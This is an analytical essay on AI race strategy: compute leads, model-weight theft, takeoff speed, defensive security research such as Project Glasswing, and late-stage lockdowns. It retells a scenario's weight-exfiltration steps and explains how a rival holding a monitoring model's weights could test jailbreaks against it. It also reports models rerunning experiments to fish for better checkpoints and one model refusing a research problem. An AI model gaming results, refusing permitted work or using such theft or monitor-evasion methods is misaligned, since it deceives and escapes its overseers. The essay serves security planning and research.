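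Chips also matter more as AI takes over the research. In Greenblatt's formula, if both sides have the same human researchers, a side with five times as much compute does research only twice as fast. Once AI does the work, the extra chips supply extra researchers as well as extra experiments. The formula's exponents for researchers and compute add up to 1, so five times as much compute then makes research five times as fast.

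### What one stolen model gives the rival

In steady progress, a stolen model is mainly a product that goes out of date within months, though it also helps somewhat with research. *AI 2027* estimates that China could speed up its research by nearly 50 percent by stealing the model that makes the American company's research 1.5 times as fast. In an acceleration, the thief gets a research workforce, limited in size by the number of chips the thief has to run it. In a very fast takeoff, the stolen model could be enough to start the rival's own takeoff, though the leader may be far ahead by the time the rival gets the model running.

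The table below applies the lead formula to a project with five times its rival's compute, with the multiplier speeding up improvements in methods. It also shows how much the leader can do in the six weeks a rival might need to steal a finished model and set it up.

| Progress multiplier | Lead from chips if methods leak at once | Ordinary algorithmic progress during a six-week copying delay |
|---|---|---|
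| 1 | 7 months | 6 weeks |
| 10 | 1 month | 14 months |
| 50 | 1 week | Nearly 6 years |

The last figure is probably too high, because methods would run into diminishing returns. Even so, a delay that hardly matters today could become the leader's largest advantage. Assuming full visibility means assuming that rivals get everything *soon*, and at a multiplier of 50, getting it in a day is vastly different from getting it in six weeks.

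### How much time a theft costs

Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, gave a worked example in an online discussion about protecting models from theft. The leader has a model that can automate about 90 percent of AI research tasks. At full speed, the leader needs four months to train a much better model and another four to reach something close to superintelligence, or eight months in total. A rival with a fifth of the compute steals the starting model. The rival needs 20 months for each step, or 40 months in total.

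Neither side knows these numbers exactly, and each knows less about the other than about itself. The leader thinks each of its own steps will take 2 to 8 months, while the rival thinks the leader's steps could take 1 to 16. The estimates for the rival's steps are five times as long, so the rival thinks each of its own steps will take 10 to 40 months, while the leader thinks they could take 5 to 80. All of these are 80 percent ranges.

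Levin then compares ranges for a single step as if they covered the whole process. For two steps, the numbers double, assuming that a slow first step means an equally slow second one.

| Time to superintelligence after the theft | In the leader's view | In the rival's view |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 4 to 16 months | 2 to 32 months |
| Rival | 10 to 160 months | 20 to 80 months |

The ranges still overlap. The leader can imagine taking 16 months while the rival takes 10, and the rival can imagine finishing in 20 months while the leader takes 32. If the ranges follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale and the two sides' completion times are independent, each side gives the rival about a 9 percent chance of winning. The chance is lower if the same technical problems would delay them both. Levin's conclusion that both sides think the rival could "easily" win is therefore too strong.

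But 9 percent may be enough to make both race. In Levin's example, each government fears that the other's superintelligence would undermine nuclear deterrence and lead to its own defeat, which it considers only somewhat better than extinction. Neither can verify a promise by the other to spend half its compute on safety.

Without the theft, the rival would need about 18 months, with a range of 12 to 24, to reach the starting point. Its expected total would be 58 months instead of 40, and the earliest finish the leader has to worry about would be at 22 months instead of 10. If the leader needs 8 months at full speed, it would have 14 months to spare instead of 2. On this cautious estimate, one theft shortens the leader's margin by a year. Levin gives margins of 17 and 5 months, which differ by the same amount.

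Levin's example assumes that progress is proportional to compute, so the spare time can also be expressed as a share of compute. A leader with 22 months could devote 64 percent of its compute to safety and still finish on time. With 10 months, it could devote only 20 percent.

In Levin's scenario, the rival steals only once. Under the full-visibility assumption, it would also copy each later model. If copying took six weeks each time, the rival would have superintelligence after about nine and a half months, with a fifth as many copies of it as the leader. The leader would have superintelligence to itself for six weeks, but this would give it a lasting advantage only if it could use that time to stop the rival from catching up.

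### Can a gradual takeoff still be decisive?

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a gradual takeoff could give one project a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could take over the world if it tried. He thought a 30-year technological lead would have been enough during the Industrial Revolution. If progress during an AI takeoff is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 years or even 0.3 years should be enough, and technology companies often have leads that long. He suggested that nobody dominated the world during the Industrial Revolution partly because spies had decades to steal ideas and whole economies to steal them from. A company in an AI takeoff could keep its ideas secret for the few years that mattered.

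If rivals see everything, a project cannot hoard ideas. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo (2021) explains another flaw in his earlier argument, which is that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart get farther apart in meters as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind behind both cars, representing ideas that everyone can use, the gap in seconds shrinks. A project that makes only a small part of the world's progress will therefore find it very hard to keep a three-year lead as everything speeds up.

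Kokotajlo called his original argument wrong, but he still thinks the lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress speeds up. A commenter suggested that dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If the commenter is right, a shorter lead in time might not hurt the leader, because its AI could be just as far ahead in ability. Kokotajlo also guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had disagreed with him, accepted that a major nation could pull ahead and win a war, but thought this much less plausible for a company.

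A rival that sees everything benefits from that 30 percent too. Chips are then the main remaining difference between the two sides, and a nation is more likely than a single company to have an overwhelming number of them.

Leaders can also spy on their rivals. In the discussion of his 2019 argument, Kokotajlo pointed out that one company can keep its secrets, with effort, but the rest of the world contains so many groups that some of them will leak or sell what they know to the company. Spying works less well against a single, tightly guarded state project, and a project that is behind has fewer ideas worth stealing.

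Spying could still tell the leader how much time it has. In Levin's example, a leader that learned the rival's estimate of 20 to 80 months would know that even its own slow case, 16 months, would probably be fast enough. By the same calculation as before, the rival's chance of winning falls from 9 percent to about 2 percent.

### A theft that narrows the gap

*AI 2027* describes a hypothetical theft during an acceleration in AI progress. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, a model that triples the leading American company's pace of algorithmic progress. They use an insider's credentials to take control of about 25 servers and extract the encryption keys through a flaw in how the chips handle data. Each server sends out about 4 percent of a 3-terabyte file, and the whole transfer takes less than two hours. A monitoring system detects the transfer too late to stop it.

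The Chinese project was about six months behind the American company in mid-2026. By August 2027, the theft has cut that gap to two months. The Chinese project has a multiplier of 10 and about 10 percent of the world's AI compute, while the American company has a multiplier of 25 and 20 percent of the compute. But the Chinese project then falls behind again because it has fewer chips.

"Two months behind" understates how much work the Chinese project has left. In June, the American company was making algorithmic progress at 10 times the ordinary rate. If that multiplier rose evenly to 25 by August, the company made about 35 months of ordinary progress in two months. The Chinese project, at its own August pace, would need three and a half months to repeat it.

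In the scenario, China steals only one model. The American company then closes many of the fast connections out of its data centers, so copying its next model, which is about 10 terabytes, would take more than three months. With algorithmic progress running at 25 times the ordinary rate, the leader makes over six years of ordinary progress in three months. If takeoff is fast, slowing a thief down can therefore be almost as good as stopping the theft. Smaller models or better compression would weaken this defense. One of the scenario's authors also said later that the choice between one theft and several had been a toss-up.

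The scenario is useful here because its numbers are explicit enough to check, though it isn't evidence that events will go this way. The numbers also show how much depends on chips. In the story, American officials consider taking other companies' data centers and giving them to the leader, which would raise its share of the world's compute to 50 percent. The leader would then have five times China's compute, the same ratio as in Levin's example.

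### Which speed does the evidence point to?

AI is already speeding up AI research, but tests in 2026 found little sign that it can invent important new methods on its own. The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Each model worked on up to eight research problems, such as selecting training data. To separate judgment from programming skill, a different model coded and ran the experiments on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts attempted the problems under the same limits, and the study compared each model with the best human attempt.

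Claude Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the problems. On the others, it reached scores comparable to the experts', who used 2.3 times as much computing time (plausible range 1.15 to 4.4). Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Among the leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

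If that trend applied to research generally, a model six months newer would be four times as efficient with experiments. For a rival six months behind, stealing it would be worth almost as much as getting five times as many chips for experiments. The leader could use the same model with its own larger supply of chips. Prime Intellect, an AI company, also found large gaps between models when it had them look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the rest. In an acceleration, it matters a lot which model a thief gets.

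Other results from Jaffe and Sherburn are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final solutions, ignoring how quickly they found them, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. The researchers classified 540 submissions and found no invented component in any of them, or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. This is a demanding standard, which none of the human experts' submissions met either. The problems were also easy to score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, the models' efficiency roughly halved, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop.

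*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test, in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new training technique. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and Sol seems to have copied older ideas to get there. Fable 5's technique didn't help. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to benefit from random variation, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

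GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also failed to match the human method, even though their training data probably included it. Even a capable AI may not get the full benefit of a method from a description alone, so a rival that steals the working code has a real advantage over one that steals only the idea. Under the full-visibility assumption, rivals have both the code and the idea.

The test covered only one invention, and newer models have since come out. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects to such benchmarks more generally, arguing that AI agents do well when success is easy to check, which it often isn't in research. The AI companies report more progress in their own work. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research, but that AI could not yet design its own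 successor without human help. The percentage doesn't measure the importance of the decisions people still made.

Forecasters disagree about what comes next. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model with settings that Kokotajlo had chosen in August, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that performance on large-scale research will improve as quickly as performance on their small, easily scored problems.

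In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His argument starts from AI's success in fields where answers can be checked, so it depends on whether AI research is similar enough to those fields. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he agrees with critics that current models' weak ability to learn on the job limits their usefulness in ordinary work.

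In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz 2026), Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

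Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and they call for experiments. That is a good reason not to rely on any one date, but a project can plan without a precise one. Late 2026 seems best described as the early part of an acceleration, and even on Erdil's estimate, a very fast takeoff is too likely to ignore.

### Which strategy suits each speed?

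Steady progress favors defensive security research. A seven-month lead is too short to secure a lasting advantage, and rivals will soon have models just as good at hacking. But companies and governments have time to install the fixes that the leader's models find, and the leader can use its extra chips to find more.

In an acceleration, computing power becomes the most valuable advantage, because chips determine how many AI researchers each side can run. But to make the most of its chips, the leader has to protect at least the models that do its research. Levin's example suggests that preventing one theft at this stage could be worth a year.

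A very fast takeoff favors late-stage protections, because delaying a thief by a few weeks could be worth years of ordinary progress. Chips still help, but Aschenbrenner's objection that a narrow win leaves no time for safety is strongest in this case. Defensive research has to come earlier, because hospitals and power companies can't replace their software in a week.

Even if a project needs protection only late in development, it has to start preparing early. In *AI 2027*'s security forecast, getting from SL3 to SL5 takes about twelve months, but the leader in Levin's example goes from automating most AI research to superintelligence in eight months. If it began the security work only when that takeoff started, it would finish about four months after reaching superintelligence.

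## Does it pay to put defensive security research first?

Putting defensive security research first is worthwhile when defenders can deploy a fix before a rival gets an equally capable model. That is realistic for a web browser that updates itself, or for a new cipher that nobody uses yet. It is much harder for hospitals and power stations, and hardest for biological defense. In 2026 AI models found tens of thousands of software flaws, far faster than people fixed them. A project that expects to be spied on has to worry that a rival will steal the list of flaws.

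### Work that keeps its value after a leak

A project that expects its model to leak still has it to itself for perhaps six weeks if a rival steals the weights, or about six months if the rival has to train its own. If the project spends this time building a better model, the rival will soon have that too. It could instead use the model to make its own side harder to attack.

The results of defensive security research are useful even if rivals can read all of them. Once a company has installed a patch that removes a flaw, an attacker who studies the patch can't use that flaw against the company. Cryptographers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle design their ciphers to stay secure even when the enemy knows how they work. A stockpile of medicines protects people even if a rival knows about it, though a rival that knows its exact contents could choose a disease those medicines don't treat.

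The leader's extra chips also help here, because the leader can run more copies of the model to search for flaws. But attackers can use the same model to find flaws, so it matters whether defenders or attackers benefit more when both have it.

### Why more searching can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that whether a technology favors attack or defense can change as both sides spend more. They measure the balance by dividing the defender's investment by the smallest investment with which an attacker could expect a given degree of success, so a higher ratio means an easier attack. If a company spends $3 million on security and an attacker needs at least $1 million to break in, the ratio is 3.

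In their simple model, a program has *N* undiscovered flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them at random, and a defender independently finds *D* and fixes them. The defender misses any given flaw with probability 1 − *D*/*N*, so the attacker can expect to have *A*(1 − *D*/*N*) flaws that still work.

If a program has 1,000 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 100, they will rarely find the same ones, and the attacker is left with 90 that the defender missed. If each finds 500, the attacker is left with 250. But if each finds 900, the defender has missed only 100, and the attacker is left with 90 again. Greater effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

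Some kinds of conflict may never reach the later stage. Interceptor missiles sometimes miss, and a warship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect the attacker to keep gaining an advantage as both sides add missiles.

The software model counts a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write a patch and users have to install it. If that happens for only a fraction *f* of the flaws the defender finds, the attacker keeps *A*(1 − *fD*/*N*). For a program with 1,000 flaws, the attacker would keep the following numbers:

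| Flaws each side finds | Defender patches all it finds | Defender patches half | Defender patches a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 95 | 99 |
| 500 | 250 | 375 | 475 |
| 900 | 90 | 495 | 819 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 900 |

Unless defenders patch more than half of the flaws they find, extra searching by both sides always helps the attacker. Having more chips helps the defender but doesn't remove the problem. If the defender finds 500 flaws and the attacker finds 100, the attacker can still use 50 when the defender patches everything it finds, and 95 when it patches a tenth.

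A rival with a stolen copy of the leader's model will probably find many of the same flaws as the leader. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favors the defender, because patches then close most of the flaws the attacker discovers. But the leader gets this advantage only if it patches the flaws in time. Otherwise the rival will tend to find the flaws that the leader found and left open.

### When publishing a flaw helps defenders

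A project that finds a flaw also has to decide whom to tell. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains when publishing dangerous knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. Publication does less harm if attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway or couldn't use it, and more good if a defense exists and people can easily adopt it.

Software flaws meet these conditions well, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and users can get it over the internet. Locks meet them less well. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Nuclear engineering is a worse fit than locks, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI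 are also harder to defend against than software flaws, because they exploit useful habits such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

Publishing a flaw tells a rival state nothing new if that state already sees everything, but other attackers can learn from it. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to most help attackers who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves, which probably describes many criminal groups. A project therefore shouldn't publish every unpatched flaw merely because one or two states may already know about them.

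### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic put the head-start argument into practice on April 7, 2026, by letting selected organizations use its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to secure their software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that defenders had to act quickly because models with similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would misuse them. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. In June, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

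The model found flaws that people and automated tools had missed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to that machine. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times.

Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit, which is a working method of attacking through the flaw. On about fifteen benchmarks, most of which tested exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step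 attacks.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organizations, recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But the organizations had begun to spend much more on searching, so older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

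This result is awkward for the strategy because the clearest improvement was in exploit writing, the skill attackers need. But exploit writing also helps defenders. A model that can write an exploit can prove that a flaw is real, which spares people from checking false alarms.

### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

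The gap between findings and fixes widened from early September to early November, as Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in early September. The security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a total of 37,966 findings in early November, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed.

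These figures understate how useful Glasswing was. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, not what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic also misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce. And nobody had told maintainers about most of the findings, so they couldn't fix those flaws.

A fairer measure is the share of reported flaws that maintainers have fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites VulnCheck's count of 217 fixed flaws and 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported. The fixed share is about 4 percent, far below the half needed in the extended model before more searching helps defenders.

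Companies do much better at fixing flaws when they control the code. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used its Claude Opus 4.7 model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, largely in their own code. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

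Alpha-Omega's guide for open-source maintainers, *Handling Your First GHSA*, explains that they are mostly unpaid volunteers. Paid staff could do some of the work. *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the software company Red Hat dealt with nearly twice as many flaws as are listed as fixed on Anthropic's public list.

So far, attackers have exploited few of the flaws that AI has found. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), the share of all catalogued flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

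Even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays steady, the number exploited rises with the total. Alpha-Omega cites a count of 88,601 flaws by October 29, up 125 percent from the same date in 2025. If 1.4 percent of those were exploited, that would be about 1,240 flaws, compared with 550 a year earlier. Some of the increase may come from better record-keeping, but defenders still have more than twice as many urgent patches to install.

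### How a patch can arm an attacker

Lohn (2026) testified to a US congressional commission, in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, that getting patches into real systems is harder than writing them. Some machines can't easily be shut down or restarted, and a faulty update occasionally crashes the computers it was meant to protect, so operators have good reasons to test a patch before installing it.

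Before users install a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what flaw the patch fixes. AI makes this faster. Lohn warns that an American lead in finding flaws, and even in writing patches, could "inadvertently hand a deluge of intrusion tools to our adversaries".

Lohn also thinks that AI companies become more tempting targets for theft when they hold backlogs of undisclosed flaws. In the example with 1,000 flaws, suppose the leader has found 500 and its side has patched 50 of them, while a rival with a fifth of the chips has found 100. Without the leader's list, the rival would have about 95 usable flaws. With it, the rival would have about 500, counting the 450 unpatched flaws on the list and 50 that the leader missed.

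A rival with the leader's model could eventually find most of those 450 itself. The list mainly saves the rival time and chips, so it is most useful to one that has few chips or wants to attack soon. The leader can reduce this danger by searching no faster than its side can patch. If it keeps searching and slows only its reports to maintainers, the list will keep growing.

Anthropic usually publishes the details of a flaw about 45 days after a patch becomes available, so that users can install it first. If the patch takes two weeks to write, even a well-run process takes about two months. A rival that gets the model running after six weeks would have more than two weeks to attack people who have not yet updated. A rival six months behind would be too late to use that flaw against anyone who updates promptly.

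*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organizations that are slow to adopt new technology, and observes that a balance favoring defense over attack helps only defenders who invest in defense. Many organizations don't; a small hospital, for example, may have nobody whose job is to install patches. If AI makes both attackers and well-funded defenders faster, the hospital is worse off than before.

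Lohn's earlier paper, *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), found that a small change in relative speed can also have a large effect. Suppose an attacker has to get past ten layers of defense before anyone notices. With even odds at each layer, about one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If a faster attacker has a 60 percent chance at each layer, about one in 165 succeeds, which is equivalent to making six times as many attempts. Defenders can slow attackers down by limiting how much data leaves a network or by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

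AI may eventually shorten the wait for patches. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) imagine networks in which AI finds and repairs flaws in running software without waiting for the vendor. They call this speculation and note that it isn't clear who would be liable if a repair broke something.

Simpler measures could help sooner. Lohn says that most major intrusions have exploited careless mistakes, such as default passwords and unencrypted data. An AI system could search a hospital's network for them and explain to the staff how to fix them. Once the staff had done so, a rival that had watched would have learned little it could use.

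### Fixing ciphers before anyone relies on them

Cryptography can suit the strategy better, because experts usually examine a new scheme for years before anyone depends on it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers intended it to resist quantum computers, which could break many signatures now in use. By July 2026 it had survived two years of expert review.

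That month, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic announced an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found it in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. Each bit of key strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving a scheme's strength from 128 bits to 64 should cut the work of breaking it from about 2^128 steps, which is far beyond any computer, to about 2^64, which a state could manage.

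HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the withdrawal required no software updates. If a rival had found the attack first and kept it secret, the United States might have adopted HAWK, and the rival might then have been able to forge signatures until someone else discovered the attack.

Replacing a cipher that is already in use is much slower, because manufacturers have built it into bank cards, software and equipment worldwide. A replacement also can't protect encrypted messages that a rival has already copied and can decrypt later. A project with only a few months should therefore start with the schemes that people are about to adopt.

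### Why biology is harder

Biological defenses can't be updated automatically, as software can. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that there is still no vaccine for HIV, despite decades of work. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable protein prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Having a better model may therefore help little once a rival has one that is good enough to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may increase that advantage.

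Even when a treatment is possible, it may come too late. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first widely used vaccines that December. Eleven months was exceptionally fast for a vaccine, but it is still longer than the head start a project is likely to have. Design took only a small part of that time, so AI could speed it up and still leave most of the wait for trials and manufacturing.

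Governments could instead prepare for a wide range of attacks. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet suggest a distributed system of rapid countermeasures if the ability to make biological or chemical weapons becomes widespread. They also warn that governments have always been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never arise.

Masks and better ventilation would work against many airborne diseases, so a rival that knew about them couldn't easily get around them by choosing a different disease. But governments can buy these without a frontier model. A project that wants to help should press governments to start years ahead, rather than wait for the few months when it has the best model.

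### Could AI make the project itself easier to secure?

A project could also use its models to stop further leaks. In a 2024 essay, *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that people who worry about the theft of very powerful models tend to forget that the company will have those models to help with security. AI labor could make it practical to take precautions that would be too tedious or intrusive if people had to carry them out.

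An AI could read every command that employees type, block the dangerous ones and refer doubtful ones to a person. It could also take over jobs that require risky access. An engineer would ask for a server change in plain English instead of needing the kind of access that makes theft possible. The AI could write the detailed permissions that limit each program to what it needs, which few people outside the military do because they find it so annoying. It could also investigate far more suspicious events than a human team has time for.

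A spy might try to fool the AI with a jailbreak, a message that gets a model to ignore its instructions. Shlegeris thinks spies would have trouble practicing. A jailbreak might take a hundred attempts to get right, and the company could catch and fire the spy after the first.

This argument is much weaker under the full-visibility assumption. A rival that has the monitoring model's weights can run it on its own computers, test messages until one works, and send that one to its spy. The company could keep replacing the monitor, but that helps only if it replaces each version before the rival steals it. Shlegeris also suggests hiding the suspect's own words from the AI during some investigations, which should work even against a rival that has the weights.

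Readers of the essay raised practical doubts. One pointed out that an AI can't monitor what a company doesn't record, and that keeping good records of everything is a huge investment. Employees might also leave for a competitor if security slowed them down. Another reader warned that the security AI would become the best target in the company, because an intruder who took control of it could delete evidence and frame honest employees.

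Shlegeris is "very unsure" how far these methods would reduce the overall risk, but more confident that they could stop insiders from taking large amounts of data. The methods are therefore a promising way to protect model weights, which are large files. They would do much less to protect algorithmic secrets, which a researcher can remember.

### Where a few months are enough

A head start leaves defenders better off if they can find a weakness, fix it and deploy the fix before the rival is ready to attack. The following judgments are rough and are based on the assumption that the rival will use its copy of the model aggressively.

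| What defenders want to protect | Rival six weeks behind | Rival six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers, cloud services and other software that its maker can update quickly | Defenders probably gain | Defenders gain |
| Open-source software with volunteer maintainers | Attackers probably gain | Defenders gain if somebody pays for the fixes |
| Hospital and industrial equipment | Attackers gain | Attackers probably gain |
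| Ciphers still under review | Defenders gain | Defenders gain |
| Ciphers already in wide use | Attackers probably gain | Defenders can protect only the most urgent systems |
| People, from a new disease | Attackers gain | Attackers probably gain |

For open-source software, the outcome depends heavily on how an AI project spends its money. Anthropic offered Glasswing's participants up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Participants can use the model to find flaws and write patches, but volunteers still have to review and release those patches, and more reports won't give them more time to do it. An AI project that expects its model to leak should move a larger share of its budget toward paying maintainers, testing patches and helping users install them.

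Hospitals and factories need to start looking for flaws in their systems before the most capable model exists. Anthropic says publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws, even if they miss some that Mythos Preview would catch. Operators who use the public models now will have fewer old weaknesses left when a rival gets a better model.

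## What protections can be added late in development?

A frontier AI project can tighten its security shortly before its most important model exists, but much of the preparation takes years. It could plan a timed lockdown, accepting leaks at first and then isolating the few steps that decide the outcome, such as training the first model that can do most AI research by itself. It could also build protections into the model or the chips, though most of these only make a stolen copy harder to use or help trace it and prove the theft. The exception is encryption that lets a model run only on chosen chips. It could stop even a rival who knows the whole design, but today's chips don't fully support it.

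### Why wait?

Methods go out of date, and strict security is expensive to maintain. If rivals would discover most methods on their own within about six months, a method that leaks two years before the decisive step will probably do the project very little harm at that step. A lockdown that starts six months before the step protects nearly all the methods that rivals would not otherwise have by the time it happens.

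Suppose a project has 18 months of work left before its decisive model, and strict security slows its research by a quarter. Locking down immediately would make the work take 24 months, while locking down only for the last six months' worth of work would make it take 20. Waiting therefore saves four months, more than half of the seven-month lead that a project gets from having five times as many chips as its rivals when every method leaks.

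Staff may also tolerate a short lockdown better than a long one. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) warned that the extreme compartmentalization of secret government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" in AI. She said engineers don't want to move to the desert to work beside a data center. But they might agree to do so for six months if they believed those months were decisive.

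Some security work gets easier as AI becomes able to do more of it, but AI can't do much to speed up construction or staff vetting. A project that plans to tighten security late should therefore secure its buildings, chips and staff first.

### The model stolen the day before

The argument for waiting is stronger for methods than for models. In the online discussion where Levin gave his example of a stolen model, another participant said the real question was when a project will have extreme security, since it will probably want it eventually. In this participant's scenario, a company with weak security builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster. The company's reasons are commercial, so the risk of theft doesn't deter it. China steals the model immediately, and the American government secures the company only after the theft.

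The company's later models are safe, but China already has an AI research workforce, so the United States has to race toward AI much smarter than people to stay ahead. If the company had been ready to lock down earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead, a stronger negotiating position and probably more time before anyone built such AI.

A stolen model that can do research can help build its own successor, whereas a stolen method goes out of date. In Levin's example, one such model theft cut the leader's margin by a year. The lockdown therefore has to begin before the project trains its first model that can do research. Waiting until tests reveal what the model can do may be too late, because the weights could have been stolen during training.

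One reply is that an unprepared project would have to stop and build its security, and that the pause might be welcome. The participant doubted that a project would stop, especially if progress was fast. The pause would also come too early, because it would be more useful once the project had a very capable model to help with safety research. A project that had prepared its security could choose to pause then.

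Someone else in the discussion doubted that extreme security would ever happen, because attackers have a huge advantage over any system that needs the internet or gives thousands of people access. A serious lockdown therefore has to take the system off the internet and give far fewer people access. It also has to stop a rival from secretly using the model on the project's own servers, since a rival who could do that would not need to copy it.

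### How much warning a lockdown needs

*America's Superintelligence Project* claims that security "can't be bolted on later", because essential infrastructure takes years to build and nobody can redesign a chip overnight. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner also expects weight security to take years of preparation and practice, and thinks methods already need protection. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* makes the slightly milder claim that building in security features from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and sometimes necessary.

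The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to make a late lockdown possible. It brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard starts with the measures that take longest, such as secure buildings and new chip features, which Thiergart and colleagues say companies can't add at short notice. They are thinking particularly of the period leading up to fully automated AI research.

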